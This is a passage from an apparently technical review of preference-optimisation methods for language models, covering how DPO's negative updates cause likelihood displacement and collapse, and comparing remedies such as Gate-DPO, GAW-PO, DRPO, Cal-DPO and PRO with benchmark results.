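With m⁺ = 1 and m⁻ = 0, the policy settles at 1 without negative updates, at 2 when ρ = 0.5, and at 10 when ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 it drifts forever. Moderate negative feedback therefore moves the policy beyond the good examples, which may be an improvement, but too much moves it past any sensible answer. DPO weights the preferred and rejected responses in each pair equally, which corresponds to ρ = 1, though this weight shrinks and so slows the drift.

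Huo and colleagues tested this in a simulated task whose best action lay beyond the good examples. As ρ increased, reward on new cases first rose above the positive-only level, then collapsed. Removing the negative updates on distant actions prevented the collapse, while removing those on nearby actions did not. Because they designed the task so that mild repulsion would move the policy toward the best action, the experiment shows only that negative updates can help in this way.

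Diffusion models may resemble the continuous case, because their losses use squared errors. The worse a model already is at removing noise from a rejected video, the harder a gradient step on that error pushes it. Huo and colleagues did not test this, but it would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that too much DPO training seriously harmed video quality. (The darkened frames in Furuta and colleagues' experiment have a simpler explanation, since the reward favoured them.)

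Fresh samples do not fully protect against squeezing. *SPS* (2026) argues that it also occurs in GRPO and gradually reduces variety. A long response will usually contain a few tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and a small batch may not include enough likely ones to balance them. GRPO's positive updates also sharpen the distribution, so a loss of variety need not come from the negative updates. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) addresses squeezing in GRPO by deriving a score to identify harmful tokens before the model is updated.

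The refusal experiment is a more serious complication, because each model had written both responses itself. Sampling from the model avoids very unlikely negatives but tends to produce similar pairs. DPO on a separate set of responses, written by a variety of models and labelled by people, caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals. So on-policy data help reduce squeezing but may make the similarity problem worse.

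### Remedies that weaken the push-down

Many remedies multiply the push-down by some w between 0 and 1 and leave the push-up alone. The update for a pair can then be split into two parts:

∇log π(y⁺|x) − w · ∇log π(y⁻|x) = w · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)] + (1 − w) · ∇log π(y⁺|x)

The first part is the DPO direction and the second is SFT on the preferred response. Weakening the push-down therefore changes the update's direction in the same way as adding a likelihood term for the preferred response. Both move DPO back towards positive-only training, which they reach when w = 0.

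Razin and colleagues added such a likelihood term in the refusal experiment. It prevented the fall in refusals, but refusal rates rose less than when the researchers removed the most similar pairs.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push-down only for responses that have become unlikely. Their loss is

Gate-DPO loss = −average of log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − g · log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

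g = σ(α · (s − τ))

The number s summarises the token probabilities of the dispreferred response. It is their geometric mean in one version and their 10th percentile in the other. The gate g is close to 1 when s is well above the threshold τ, and shrinks when s is below it. Training treats g as a constant when computing the gradient. Tajwar and colleagues used a cruder gate of the same kind, which stopped training from pushing down responses below a set probability.

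The gate also indirectly prolongs learning about the preferred response. In ordinary DPO, when the dispreferred response's probability collapses, the gap between the two responses widens, which shrinks the weight on the whole pair and ends learning about the preferred response. With the gate, the gap in the loss grows more slowly.

These are the changes in log-likelihood for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of dialogue preferences:

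| Method | Gap between the pair | Preferred response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, mean | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

DPO produced nearly the widest gap between the preferred and rejected responses while making the preferred response much less likely, so the gap alone is a poor measure of success. Gate-DPO reversed this fall but produced a smaller gap. It made the preferred response more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets that Mouiche and Bahi tried. The fall under ordinary DPO varied a lot between models. On the same dialogue data, the preferred response lost 6.2 with Qwen1.5-7B and only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B.

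The first gate can reduce the push-down on a pair to 0.7% of its normal size, which is practically the same as training on the preferred response alone. The second never reduces it below 44% but worked about as well, so shutting off the push-down seems unnecessary. DPO-Shift, which weakens the push-down for all pairs alike, hardly helped. But the reduction was probably slight, because the likelihood of dispreferred responses fell almost as far as in ordinary DPO.

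The evidence that gating improves answers is weaker. Across 32 comparisons, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models' responses in 52.0% to 68.7% of cases, but there were only 30 prompts, and even 30 independent verdicts would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. All the comparisons favoured gating, but they reuse the same prompts and two of the same models.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, choose a separate weight for each token of the dispreferred response. A rejected solution to a maths problem may contain correct arithmetic that the model should keep. Their method computes the inner product between the gradient for each rejected token and the gradient for the preferred response, and another with the average gradient over all the preferred responses in the dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score s_t, and the token's weight is

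w_t = σ(−s_t / largest |s_t| in the response)

Tokens that would change the model in the same direction as preferred responses get the lowest weights. All the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so the method also weakens the push-down overall, by about half on average. Computing the scores took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

With Olmo 3 7B, the average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 39.9 before preference training to 41.0 with DPO and 42.0 with GAW-PO. That comparison is not very informative, because GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's. Dutulescu and colleagues then gave both methods the same learning rate and varied β. DPO did best near β = 0.02, and at 0.002 the model lost almost all of its ability. GAW-PO scored 47.8 at 0.002, higher than DPO at any β they tried.

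Dutulescu and colleagues also ran two controls at β = 0.002. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 produced an average score of 45.7, and random weights produced 44.5. About three quarters of GAW-PO's improvement over the starting model therefore came from roughly halving the push-down, which amounts to mixing SFT on the preferred response back into DPO. Choosing the tokens carefully added another 2.1 points, more than half of it from a single programming benchmark, HumanEval+. They do not report a run with no push-down, which would have shown how much the remaining push-down contributed.

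Huo and colleagues' remedy, DRPO, applies to training on fixed collections of good and bad responses. It leaves positive updates alone and multiplies each negative one by

exp(−λ · max(0, D − τ)/c), where D = −log π(y|x)

The push-down keeps its full strength while the response's probability π is above a threshold. Below that threshold, its weight shrinks as a power of π. When λ = c, the weight is proportional to π, which gives the loss on probability described earlier. Repeated pushes then make the response's probability fall roughly as 1/t after t steps instead of exponentially.

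One test of DRPO used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-0.5B trained repeatedly on a fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions. With eight attempts per puzzle, it solved 15.7% of held-out puzzles with DRPO, 14.0% with positive-only training and 14.2% when all negative updates were equally weakened. These are the best results from a small search with two random seeds, so DRPO's lead is tentative. DPO solved 8.5%, and only 66% of its answers were valid expressions, compared with 99% for DRPO. The DPO run started from a model that had already had some SFT on the task, and DPO made it worse. The theory predicts this decline when negatives are reused endlessly, but DPO also differs from DRPO in other ways.

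### Remedies that keep the push-down

Removing similar pairs leaves the negative gradient at full strength where the two responses clearly differ. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a major drawback, although here the model could learn little about refusing from most of the pairs.

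Ren and Sutherland suggest a stranger remedy, which is to run SFT on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses before DPO. This makes the dispreferred responses more likely, so DPO no longer pushes down something rare. With ChatGPT as judge, the model given this extra SFT won 47% of comparisons against the usually trained model before DPO, and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as judge, the second figure was 60%. The extra SFT did not stop displacement in Mouiche and Bahi's tests, where the log-likelihood of the preferred response fell by 12.2, slightly more than with ordinary DPO. So the better answers may have had a cause other than reduced displacement, or the remedy may depend on the training settings.

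Cal-DPO, which did nearly as well as gating in the table above, adds targets for the implicit rewards, +½ for the preferred response and −½ for the dispreferred one. These targets limit how far training pushes down the dispreferred response and set a level for the preferred response to reach.

Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, restores the missing part of the DPO loss. Averaging over every possible response is impossible, so PRO treats all the unlabelled responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. If the loss has a minimum and the model is flexible enough to reach it, training multiplies the total probability of the unlabelled responses under the reference model by some factor C. It multiplies the probabilities of good responses by more than C and those of bad responses by less. PRO doesn't determine each unlabelled response's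 share of the total.

With one pair per prompt, this rules out likelihood displacement at the minimum of the loss. The factors must average to 1 under the reference model, and the preferred response has the largest factor, so it must end up more likely than it began. The guarantee doesn't hold for real networks, because they share parameters between prompts and training usually stops before the minimum. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, PRO did as well as DPO or better. It also worked with single responses labelled good or bad, and performed about as well with 100 bad responses for every good one as with equal numbers.
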